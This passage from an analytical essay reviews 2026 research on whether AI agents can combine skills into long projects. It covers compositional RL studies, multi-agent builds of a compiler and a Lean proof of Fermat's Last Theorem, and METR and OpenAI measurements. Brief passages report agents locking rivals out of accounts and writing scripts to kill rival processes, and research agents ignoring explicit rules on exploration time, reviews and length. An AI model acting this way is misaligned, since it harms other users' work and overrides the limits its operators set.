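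Reinforcement learning on 12,800 combined questions then nearly doubled the scores of the model that had learned recall and reading separately. Models that had learned only one of these skills gained much less. Models that had started by imitating a small set of combined questions also gained much less, though their scores before reinforcement learning were about the same. When a model had learned both skills, as few as 50 combined examples clearly improved its scores, whichever training method the researchers used.

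Before reinforcement learning, the model with both parts typically made its first error about a fifth of the way through the chain, usually when it had to use a fact from the text. When it still made errors after training, the first came nearly three quarters of the way through, usually because it couldn't recall a fact.

However, the practice questions for these "atomic" skills, recall and reading, each required the model to follow two to five relations in a row. The model had therefore practised chaining facts before the reinforcement learning began, and it still had to learn to switch between memory and text. The experiment is good evidence that a model can't combine skills if it lacks one of them, but it doesn't establish that a model could learn to chain facts after practising only single steps.

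### When practice on short tasks was not enough

Men, Jin and colleagues reported the clearest failure in July 2026. For *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, they trained a model from scratch to follow invented recipes for alchemy, livestock farming and electronics. At each turn the model combines ingredients into a new item, until it has made the one required by the task. Some of the starting ingredients are useless.

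The researchers gave the model eight tries at each task and counted the task as solved if any try succeeded. After training on worked examples of one to five steps, the model solved 93% of tasks of that length, 0.8% of tasks with six to eight steps, and none with nine or more. Adding 5% of the available six-to-eight-step examples to the training raised its success at that length to 52%. With all of those examples added, it still solved under 3% of tasks with nine or more steps. When the researchers also added 5% of the examples with nine or more steps, it solved 11% of tasks that long, and with half of those examples it solved 79%.

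This model had also practised combining up to five steps, but it couldn't continue to a sixth. It learned only by imitation, the method that carried over poorly in the string experiment. The result is therefore strong evidence that imitating short plans doesn't teach a model to produce long ones, but weaker evidence about reinforcement learning.

Writing out more of the plan did help. Averaged over all tries, a model trained on a full range of examples to predict the result of each action before acting scored 9 percentage points higher on short tasks and 46 points higher on long ones than a model that only chose actions. But when Men and colleagues mixed twice as many inefficient plans as good ones into the training data, the model kept some of its ability on short tasks and fell to near zero on anything longer.

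He, Li and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison that September, in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They used tasks in which a model updates a data structure, such as a list. An atomic task might be to insert 4 at position 2 (counting from 0) in [1, 2, 3], which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A compound task might add two more operations, deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. They trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model only on atomic tasks and another only on compound tasks, for the same number of training steps.

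Practice on atomic tasks made the model better at those tasks but barely helped on compound ones, even when the compound task only repeated the same operation. It helped little or not at all when the compound task mixed insertions and deletions. Practice on compound tasks improved performance on both kinds. The two kinds of practice differed most in their effect when the model had to split a list into parts, process them separately and merge the results. Both copies of the model could do the individual operations almost perfectly, but as the list grew, the copy that had practiced atomic tasks soon fell to near zero on the whole task.

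Each compound problem contained at least five operations, so the copy that practised them also practised individual operations more often. This extra practice can't be the main explanation, because the two copies became about equally good at atomic tasks. But training lasted only 30 steps, and more atomic practice might have carried over further.

He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a bound:

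chance of failing the compound task ≤ C × ε.

Here ε is the error rate on atomic practice tasks, and C measures how badly those tasks cover the situations that arise in the compound one. For a ten-step task, C is at least 10, so with an error rate of 1% the best possible guarantee is a failure rate of at most 10%. If one situation is five times as common in the compound task as in practice, C rises to 50, and the guarantee weakens to 50%. If a situation never arises in practice, such as choosing which of two unfinished branches to work on, there is no guarantee at all. It is easier to infer skill at atomic tasks from success at compound ones, because a model can't reliably complete compound tasks unless it gets their first steps right.

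Results in mathematics are similar. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on separate skills after reinforcement learning, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed two of those skills together. The main counterexample is in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), where a model practised six separate kinds of programming problem, such as simulating a rotating object or a moving box, and could then write programs that combined them, which it had almost never managed before. The paper attributes this to the way code fits together, since a programmer can often merge two pieces of a simulation without a new idea. The model had probably also read many programs that do this.

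### Which structures models learn first

When a model learns a combination depends on the solution's shape as well as its length. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown to compare solutions with the same number of steps but different shapes. For example, a player can reach 24 from 1, 3, 5 and 7 with (5 + 1) × (7 − 3), which splits the work into two equal halves. Reaching 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8 takes 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). Anyone writing that expression from left to right must commit to dividing 8 before writing the complicated divisor that makes the division useful.

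The researchers made every pattern about equally common in training, because the usual way of generating puzzles produces far more simple sums than awkward divisions. They then trained models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters with reinforcement learning on three-number and four-number puzzles. The models learned balanced solutions first. Solutions with the complicated part at the beginning came next, and those with the complicated part at the end were usually the hardest.

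When a solution ended in division, the smallest model was right 88% of the time with a balanced pattern, 77% with the complicated part first and 61% with it last. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 91%, 83% and 80%, so the extra difficulty of planning ahead shrank with size. For subtraction, that difficulty disappeared in the largest model. When the researchers trained a model by imitation instead, it learned the patterns in a different order, which suggests that the order depends on the training method as well as the puzzle.

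The models also solved longer puzzles than they had practised. Given 32 tries, they found an answer to 68% to 75% of five-number puzzles and 41% to 45% of six-number ones. In another test, Park and colleagues removed the pattern A ÷ B + C and all its extensions from training, and a model still learned to use them correctly. But the three-number and four-number puzzles used in training already required two or three operations, so these models had practised combining operations from the start.

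The researchers looked for the same preference in a theorem-proving model with 32 billion parameters. In its supervised training data, 35% of the proofs that split into two parts left the larger part until last. After reinforcement learning, the share in the model's own proofs was 29% on the same problems and 13% on a new set whose reference proofs had roughly equal shares of each kind. This fits the Countdown result, though the researchers had no copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, so they compared it with its training data.

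### What each training set contained

Much of the apparent disagreement between these studies comes from differences in what the models practised. In *Select and Improve (2026)*, the models had all the individual skills they needed, but reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts brought no improvement unless earlier supervised training had included two-part examples. Yuan and colleagues' model needed no such examples, but it practised on pairs, some of which it could already solve, so it earned rewards from the beginning. A model that starts with chains of three to five parts may never solve one, and then it has no rewards to learn from.

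In November 2026, *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reported the same problem with chains of four string functions. Reinforcement learning alone left the model's score below 3%. A warm-up on worked combinations raised the score to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, with half as much training in total. *Composition-RL* (2026) tested a smaller step, from two joined mathematics problems to three, and found large gains at every model size it tried.

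| What the models practised | Where | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Single skills only | Yuan and colleagues, He and colleagues, *OMEGA* | Little or no ability to combine them; programming in *RL Grokking Recipe* was an exception |
| Only chains too long for the model to solve | *Select and Improve*, *Compositional Self-Improvement*, one condition in Motwani and colleagues | Little or no progress on long chains |
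| Worked examples of short chains, by imitation | Men and colleagues, one condition in Yuan and colleagues | Almost no success beyond the practised length |
| Short combinations, by reinforcement learning | Yuan and colleagues, *Composition-RL*, Park and colleagues | Clear gains on chains one or two steps longer |
| A series of gradually longer chains | Motwani and colleagues | Gains at every practised length and small ones up to eight problems |

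A model therefore needs some practice at combining skills, at a length where it sometimes succeeds, but it doesn't need to practise every combination or length.

*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) reports a result that still doesn't fit with the others. Models of up to 32 billion parameters learned to combine skills from supervised examples, and reinforcement learning afterwards maintained the ability without extending it to longer combinations. A handful of supervised examples was enough if they had no shortcut, but ten times as many examples with shortcuts had no effect. Reversing a string twice, for example, has a shortcut because the answer is just the original string. Ma and Anand's models had to work out a program for themselves, whereas Yuan and colleagues told their models which functions to apply and in what order.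 Finding a plan may be harder to extend by reinforcement learning than carrying one out, but nobody has tested both in the same experiment.

This partly supports Christiano's view. Training on smaller tasks can produce an ability to do larger ones, provided that some of the smaller tasks involve combining skills. Training only on isolated steps probably wouldn't produce an ability to do long tasks.

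### From small models to frontier systems

Frontier models learn from text full of multi-step proofs, programs and instructions, and developers also train them on tasks that take many actions. The failures seen after training on single skills alone are therefore weak evidence of what frontier models can do now. They are more useful as a warning about new kinds of work, where a model may know each part but have seen few examples of the whole.

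Larger models seem to combine skills better, though scores don't rise steadily with size. In *Composition-RL*, models that had practised only ordinary problems solved 40% of three-part problems at 4 billion parameters, 46% at 8 billion, 70% at 14 billion and 58% at 30 billion. Practice on two-part problems raised these scores to 69%, 74%, 80% and 78%. The two larger models gained less from this practice. Frontier models might need even less of it, but we can't estimate how much from these experiments.

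He and colleagues also repeated their comparison on a more practical task, answering requests by calling software tools. Practice on requests that needed one call didn't help much with requests that needed several, while practice on several calls helped with both. The trial was small and used a 4-billion-parameter model, and its tasks, such as calling a weather service for three cities, were much simpler than running a project.

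The tasks also leave out much of what makes projects hard. The longest had a few dozen steps. A program graded each answer as soon as the model finished, so the experiments don't show whether skills learned with quick feedback also work when feedback is slow. The researchers chose tasks whose parts they could name in advance. When a problem required a new kind of solution, practice helped much less. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, success on such problems stayed near zero, which fits Byrnes's worry about original research better than it fits a failure to combine skills.

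Of these results, training in stages is the most likely to matter for long projects, but it becomes harder as tasks get longer. In most of these experiments, practice at one length helped only with slightly longer chains. If agents behaved the same way, a developer would need tasks that take a day, then several days, then weeks, and the last stages would be limited by the shortage of month-long attempts described earlier. A harness or a team of agents might avoid some of this difficulty by dividing the work. Larger models might also make bigger jumps between stages, and measuring how big those jumps can be would do the most to improve a forecast.

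## 2026: projects of weeks and teams of agents

A model that can't run a month-long project may still be able to do every piece of it if something else divides the work and combines the results. In 2026 AI companies tried this on jobs that would take people months or years, with 16 agents in February and a thousand by November. The model, the harness and the people in charge each did part of the combining, in shares that varied a lot between projects.

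### Sixteen agents write a compiler

A compiler translates code into instructions that a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch in early 2026, without internet access. The project took two weeks, cost just under $20,000 and produced 100,000 lines of code. The compiler could build a working version of Linux for three families of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini tried.

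No agent was in charge. Each worked on its own copy of the code, and the harness was a loop that ran the same cycle again and again:

1. An agent claimed a task by putting a small text file, named after the task, in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git (software that tracks changes to code) made the second one choose another.
2. The agent did the work, merged the other agents' changes into its own copy, sent the result to the shared copy and deleted the text file.
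3. The harness started a new session with an empty context window.

The project ran over nearly 2,000 short sessions, which produced about 70,000 tokens each on average. Only files carried information from one session to the next. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, told the agents to keep progress notes up to date, and an agent stuck on a bug would often list the approaches that had already failed. Other harnesses let a session run until the context window is nearly full, have the model summarise it, and continue from the summary. The agent then doesn't have to work out again where the project stands, but any detail missing from the summary is lost unless it is also in a file.

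Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he built a system that tested changes before they could damage working code. The agents also could not keep track of time and would run tests for hours, so he added an option to run a 1% or 10% sample of the tests.

His most important intervention came when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Until then, each agent could work on a different failing test or a different small program. The kernel was one enormous task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini wrote a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed to run, the fault was in the files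 the agents' compiler had handled, and an agent could narrow it down by compiling some of those with GCC instead. Because the agents were searching different files, they found different bugs and could work in parallel again.

The agents chose their own tasks and merged their own work, which is part of managing a project. But Carlini noticed that the team was stuck, worked out why, and split one task with a single pass-or-fail result into many with quick feedback. The model mattered too. Among the earlier models he had given the same project, Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program.

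Opus 4.6's compiler produced code that ran less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Its version of one component needed to start Linux on ordinary PC processors was over 60 kilobytes, above Linux's limit of 32, so the compiler called GCC for that step. Carlini tried hard to fix several such faults but did not fully succeed, because fixes and new features often broke other things. Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who has built several widely used compilers, reviewed the code and compared it to a competent textbook implementation.

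In the MirrorCode results of April 2026, AI similarly rebuilt a 16,000-line program. Rebuilding suits agents because the original program provides the correct output for any input, as GCC did for Carlini's agents.

### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive integers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995. Formalising the proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step, including the many that mathematicians leave out as obvious. Mathematicians expected this to take years. Anthropic did it in 11 days with dozens of Claude agents, which wrote 13 million lines of code and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* dates the run to August 2026.

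The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They later succeeded with a different harness, a platform called Prove2Me. It links all the statements in a project and tracks which theorems depend on which, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory whose members helped build the platform. An agent can look up what still needs a proof instead of remembering it.

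Prove2Me also stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof, so agents can work out of order. Suppose theorem C follows from A and B. Once all three statements exist, one agent can prove A while a second proves B and a third proves that A and B together imply C. Lean guarantees that the proofs fit together. But if A turns out to be false, the third agent's work may be wasted, along with anything built on C.

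METR's definition of a long task excludes work that a thousand people could do in parallel. Formalising a proof comes close to that kind of work once somebody has chosen good intermediate statements, but choosing them requires an overview of the whole proof. Mathematicians provided much of that overview in this project, since the agents followed a published simplification of Wiles's argument. Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, added only occasional notes on priorities, such as a request to finish a theorem of Mazur's soon.

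In November, Anthropic reported a second attempt, made without Prove2Me or steering from a researcher. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) calls it a toy experiment.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1 lead and 999 helpers |
| Model | Internal model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
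| Output | About 6 billion tokens | About 2 billion tokens |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | About 1.9 million lines |
| Means of coordination | Prove2Me | Git and a shared database |
| Guidance during the run | Occasional priorities from one researcher | 19 automatic reminders of the time left |
| Head start | Lean's library of existing mathematics | The same library, a list of 60 statements to prove, the definitions they use and 47 lemmas from the first run |

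*Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes how the team organised itself. In the first ten minutes, the lead agent set up five database tables for assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work. It gave each statement to a group of 16 or 17 helpers. Less than half an hour in, the team had proved three statements, and the helpers had judged 47 others too hard for the time allowed. The lead put those 47 aside and moved almost everyone to the remaining ten, which took about 70 minutes. When the team went back to the harder statements, helpers increasingly created their own subtasks and started on them without waiting for orders.

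The hardest statement was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, on which Wiles's proof depends. One agent had earlier estimated the chance of finishing it at below 1%. When little else remained, the lead assigned about 750 helpers to it. They split it into 2,418 subtasks, nested up to ten levels deep. They had a proof after 28.4 hours, and Lean confirmed the whole theorem 18 minutes later.

This is unusually good evidence that a model can do some of a manager's job. The lead invented a filing system, dropped work that was going badly and came back to it later, whereas the older models in METR's failed runs tended to repeat themselves or give up. It is harder to say how much better the lead was than the August agents, because Anthropic changed the model, the number of agents, the harness and the starting material at the same time. The list of 60 statements also supplied the top level of the division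 of work, so the lead didn't have to devise it.

The second team did much more in parallel. Its 1,000 agents averaged 2 million tokens each, for a total of 2 billion, whereas the average agent in August produced 120 million if "dozens" means 50. A bigger team can therefore finish the same project with a shorter job for each agent. This helps developers who find it hard to train a model on long jobs, but only when the project can be split this well.

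### What the large projects have in common

Axiom Math, a start-up, had its agents formalise all of the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebra, geometry and number theory. The result is about 16 million lines long. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the staff imposed a loose hierarchy and the agents found their own tasks, though a Lean expert on the staff had to teach them some taste at first.

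In the compiler, the rebuilt program and the formalised mathematics, agents could quickly and automatically check each step, such as a bug fix or the proof of a lemma. These projects therefore test whether agents can handle long projects, but hardly test how they cope when results come late.

These projects fit the order that the claim about learning predicts, but this is only limited evidence, because the companies chose the projects, and a company that wants to announce a success needs one it can demonstrate. A fairer test would be to give agents equally long projects, some with quick checks and some without, and to publish the failures as well.

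Some projects relied on looser checks. According to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 for a prototype operating system, and the model ran more than 1,000 subagents for eight days, starting from an empty folder. The system starts on a laptop and has windows, a login screen and an installer. Anyone can see at once whether it starts, but it would take longer to find out whether it holds up in daily use, which a prototype doesn't have to do.

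People stayed much more involved in a longer project at OpenAI, where three engineers and their agents built a million-line internal product over five months. *The Emerging "Harness Engineering" Playbook* reports that the engineers wrote no code by hand. When an agent got stuck, they worked out what tool, structure or feedback it lacked and supplied it, as Carlini did for his compiler.

### The same models in two harnesses

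If both the model and the harness change between projects, comparing the projects can't show how much the harness contributed. *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, by Lin, describes a test that kept the models fixed. Lin's company, Cursor, which makes AI coding software, had agents rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, first with an old harness and then with a new one. The agents had no access to the original program, its tests or the internet. Cursor scored them on a suite of millions of database queries that they hadn't been told about.

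Both the planning and the labour in Cursor's design come from models. Planner agents split up the goal and make the design decisions, and worker agents carry out the pieces. A planner never writes code, so details don't fill its context window, and a worker never has to hold the whole project in view. The rest of the new harness consists largely of remedies for particular failures:

- When two workers changed the same file, they tended to overwrite the other's change or abandon their own. A third agent with no stake in either version now merges them.
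- Planners with different designs in mind undid each other's work. They now record decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision has to refer to the document.
- Popular files grew until everybody collided in them. Workers can now flag such a file, and the harness blocks changes until another agent has split it up.

The new harness did better with every mix of models. After four hours, it passed 73% to 85% of the tests, compared with 11% to 77% for the old one. The gap was widest with Grok 4.5, where Cursor had to pause the old harness's run before the end of its second hour.

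| Runs with Grok 4.5 | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of saved changes | 68,000 in about two hours | About a seventieth of that |
| Merge conflicts | Over 70,000 before the pause | Under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate components | 54, three of them for SQL | 9 |

The harness made an enormous difference to a weaker planner but less to the final score of a stronger one. With Claude Fable 5 planning, both harnesses eventually passed the whole suite, but the old one needed 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908. A capable model can apparently get through a badly organised project, but with a great deal of waste.

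The company was testing its own product, on a task that it knew had given the old harness trouble. Engineers devised the remedies after watching earlier teams of agents fail, so the harness in effect contains management decisions that people made in advance. A new kind of project might go wrong in ways that nobody has written a remedy for.

Lin also argues that only a few moments in a large project need the best model. Cursor's runs cost $10,565 with GPT-5.5 as both planner and worker, and $1,339 with Claude Opus 4.8 planning for a cheaper model, at similar quality. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports Anthropic's finding that Fable 5 directing cheaper workers achieved 96% of its solo performance on BrowseComp, a test of web research, at 46% of the cost. These results suggest that short, well-specified tasks no longer need a frontier model. They don't establish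 that planning needs one, because Cursor never tried a cheap planner with expensive workers.

### When a team does better than one agent

Teams of agents do best when the parts of a job don't depend on one another. In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent sends subagents to search in parallel. t3n's *Das Claude-Kollektiv* reports that this system beat a single agent by over 90% in the company's own tests in 2025. Most of the gain came from more computation, and the system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Anthropic thought it less suitable for programming, where each step tends to depend on the others.

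Google's *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found both effects in one set of experiments. A team with a central coordinator did about 80% better than a single agent at financial analysis, which is easy to divide. On a planning task whose steps had to be done in order, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. *CooperBench* (2026) gave two coding agents a feature each to add to the same program, and they succeeded about 30% less often than one agent adding both.

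Newer models have lost some of these weaknesses. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes teams of 10 to 80 agents that spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game for the web. In teams of 80, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively, but few were merged into the shared code. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because their agents avoided one another's files. Only Sonnet 5's agents both shared files and merged their work. Every model produced bad games, and it is harder to check whether a game is fun than whether code has merged. Naming a chief executive or assigning roles in the instructions made little difference.

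The same researchers set 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 programs, with a forum for sharing what they learned. Running Mythos Preview, this team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million. The team found three times as many flaws per token, but about half of its finds were outside the areas assigned to the independent agents. Within those areas, the two methods did about equally well. Twelve flaws turned up in both searches.

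Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branch the same name. This tendency limits how much a team gains from checking its own work. If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors independently, only 1% get past both, but if they miss the same errors, the second reviewer adds nothing. Cursor tries to avoid this by running its reviewers on different models and giving them different information.

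Sharing what each agent knows is harder still. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four pointed to the wrong option, and the facts known to only one agent pointed to the right one, so the agents had to combine their information to see which option was better. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance.

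Agents can also receive goals that conflict. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, and didn't tell them about one another. The agents locked one another out of accounts and wrote scripts to kill rival processes. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement.

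Ordinary office work may lie between these cases, with agents that serve different people but share a budget or a codebase. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated four such situations with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In all four, the group did worse when each person had an agent than when one agent served everybody. Naming a leader and stating clear priorities helped agents that shared a budget. For group food orders, preventing agents from placing the order until they had read their messages fixed more of the failures than trying again did.

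## Late 2026: quickly checked tasks compared with real research work

The compiler, the rebuilt database and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem all came with checks that an agent could run repeatedly, which most research lacks. In November 2026 METR tested models on work that needs judgement, and OpenAI reported how often agents finish the tasks its own researchers give them. Together with two smaller experiments, these results come closer than the original METR graph to separating the effect of feedback from the effect of task length.

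### METR's longer tasks and its judgement tasks

METR was running out of hard tasks, so in its 20 November update Kinniment and colleagues added tasks with much longer estimated human completion times, along with more open-ended ones. On tasks that a program can score, progress continued at a doubling time of 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in a year.

The trend again looks more reliable than any single model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's calculation with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The analyst couldn't rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would bias the doubling time.

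The judgement tasks had no such steady trend. One was designing new tests of AI systems, where METR's staff found none of the models' attempts useful. Feedback on this work is slow, since a designer may not learn that a test measures the wrong thing until several models have taken it. But according to Newsroom America's summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, METR also rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both verdicts can be true only if a design can meet the bar without being useful. So models are improving at this kind of work, but Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

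In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had used a similar exercise in September, when it tested Opus 5.5 before its release on a set of rated conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). The models' poor performance matters more for the claim about learning than the failed test designs do, because a person can read and score a short argument in minutes, so length can't be what makes the task hard. AI systems had by then formalised a proof that mathematicians expected to take years. If length alone determined the order in which AI systems gained skills, they should have learned to score arguments long before that.

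No program can measure how good a philosophical argument is, so people have to set the standard, and they may have an advantage at predicting what other people think. The result would be more convincing if models also did worse on short judgements that could later be checked against what happened, such as which of two experiments would work.

The most likely reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning needs a score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures of AI progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024, but warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Its measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics.

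### Six days of open-ended research

A more realistic test of judgement is to give agents a whole research question. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how a team based at Princeton did this in 2026 with two unpublished AI papers. The papers' authors wrote down their main research questions. Agents then had six days, computing power and thousands of dollars of credit to answer the questions and write their own papers. The agents couldn't have seen the answers, because the original papers weren't online. The people reviewing the agents' work had spent months on the same questions.

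The authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the logs to find out what had gone wrong:

- The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after quick tests on poor or artificial data.
- They gave up their most ambitious targets within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards.
- They finished with more than half of their credit unspent and hours left, although they could see their usage and had been encouraged to spend the money.
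- They ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to ask for a review and how long the paper could be.

These agents could check both the time and their budget, but they still stopped early with money unspent. This is some evidence against the idea that agents manage long tasks badly because they lack a clock and a budget.

The agents also received feedback from AI reviewers, who raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings and carrying on. If slow feedback explains this failure, it must have limited what the agents learned in training. Developers have few reliably graded open-ended projects from which a model could learn when criticism means it should start again. Some members of the team think the agents failed because they lacked creativity, while others think they became locked into their early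 conclusions.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and may have preferred their own approach. The team's leaders acknowledge that they are known sceptics of explosive AI progress, and they recruited collaborators who disagreed with them. One reader of the essay added that the experiment tested a harness as well as a model, since the harness determines much of how an agent budgets its time and calls in reviewers.

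### A research problem with a stopwatch

The NanoGPT speedrun is also research, but its results can be scored quickly. Volunteers compete to train a language model in the shortest time on standard hardware. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 documented steps. Anyone with an idea can test it immediately by timing a training run, though a small gain may turn out to be noise.

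METR gave six AI models the record-holding program from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each to improve it. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR checked them. METR also worked out each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people give better value than the model. The highest was $3,300.

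Even small gains like these took people a lot of work. METR estimated that volunteers had put in about 16 hours for every 1% gain, mostly on ideas that failed. By that measure, the two best models did research that would take a skilled person 16 to 24 hours, roughly in line with their scores on METR's ordinary suite. The comparison is loose because the 16-hour figure comes from interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimate, and METR considers it very uncertain.

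The models did less well when compared on cost. At $150 an hour, a 1% improvement takes about $2,500 of human labour, so $10,000 would buy about 4%, not counting the cost of computers. The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas could be used in principle, but that many weren't very original. Because their work could be scored quickly, agents could do a day or more of real research, but they still ran out of good ideas sooner than people would have for the same money.

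### How often OpenAI's researchers get what they asked for

Benchmarks don't show how well agents do the work people actually give them. OpenAI published two reports on this in 2026, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* in September and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* in November.

In the September report, OpenAI estimates success by having an AI agent go through the records of researchers' sessions with coding agents and classify each task as a success or a failure. OpenAI leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome and groups the rest by how long they would probably take a person. By this method, success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention.

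The November figures are for agents working on their own. The lower half of the table converts them into time horizons using METR's curve, treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric mean of each range's endpoints.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
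| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The horizons are rough because each curve has only two points, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. The 50% horizon grew about 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months, which is fast but slower than METR's 3.6 months. The 80% horizon hardly changed because success rose proportionately more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve.

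Researchers' choice of tasks distorts these numbers in both directions. They delegate what they expect agents to manage, which makes agents look better than they would on a random sample of the work. But as agents improve, researchers also give them harder tasks, which hides some of the improvement. For example, if researchers delegate only routine three-hour tasks in March, agents might finish 40% of them. By October agents might finish 80% of the routine tasks, so researchers also delegate an equal number of difficult ones, of which agents finish 20%. The reported rate rises from 40% to 50%, although the success rate on routine tasks has doubled. Something like this probably happened at OpenAI. The median researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 in October, up 62% in a month, and the September report describes a shift towards longer and higher-level tasks.

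Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably makes the agents look better than they are, at least for testing the claim about learning, because the work with the slowest and least clear feedback is most likely to be excluded.

In September OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with an unaided success rate of only 35% on tasks of less than a day, because the intern works under human direction on well-defined tasks, and OpenAI's definition includes no minimum success rate.

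Success also depended on the kind of work. The table combines figures from the November report and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. OpenAI didn't measure feedback, so the last column is a judgement.

| Kind of work | Unaided success | How a mistake usually comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | Quickly, if the run's own measurements show it |
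| Communication | 69% | When a colleague reads the text |
| Analysis | 58% | When somebody checks the reasoning, if anyone does |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% | In tests, then in use |
| Launching training runs | 35% | At once if the run crashes, much later if a setting is wrong |
| Code for inference and serving (running finished models) | 25% | In tests and speed measurements, then in use |

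Agents did worst at inference code, even though a program can test and time it, and did well at communication, which no program can grade. Task length may explain some of this, because checking on a training run is usually a smaller job than rewriting the software that serves a model. The standard of success may also matter, since rough work is often good enough for a status update but not for serving code. Even so, the breakdown is a reason not to assume that AI does a task well at work just because a program can check it.

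OpenAI sorted agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results, and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. This fits Christiano's picture, in which the manager's job is automated last, but the data only show what researchers delegate, and they may not have tried delegating planning.

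### Naam's case against the charts

OpenAI's agents had a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours in October, about a seventh of the 16 hours that METR gave as a minimum for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America.

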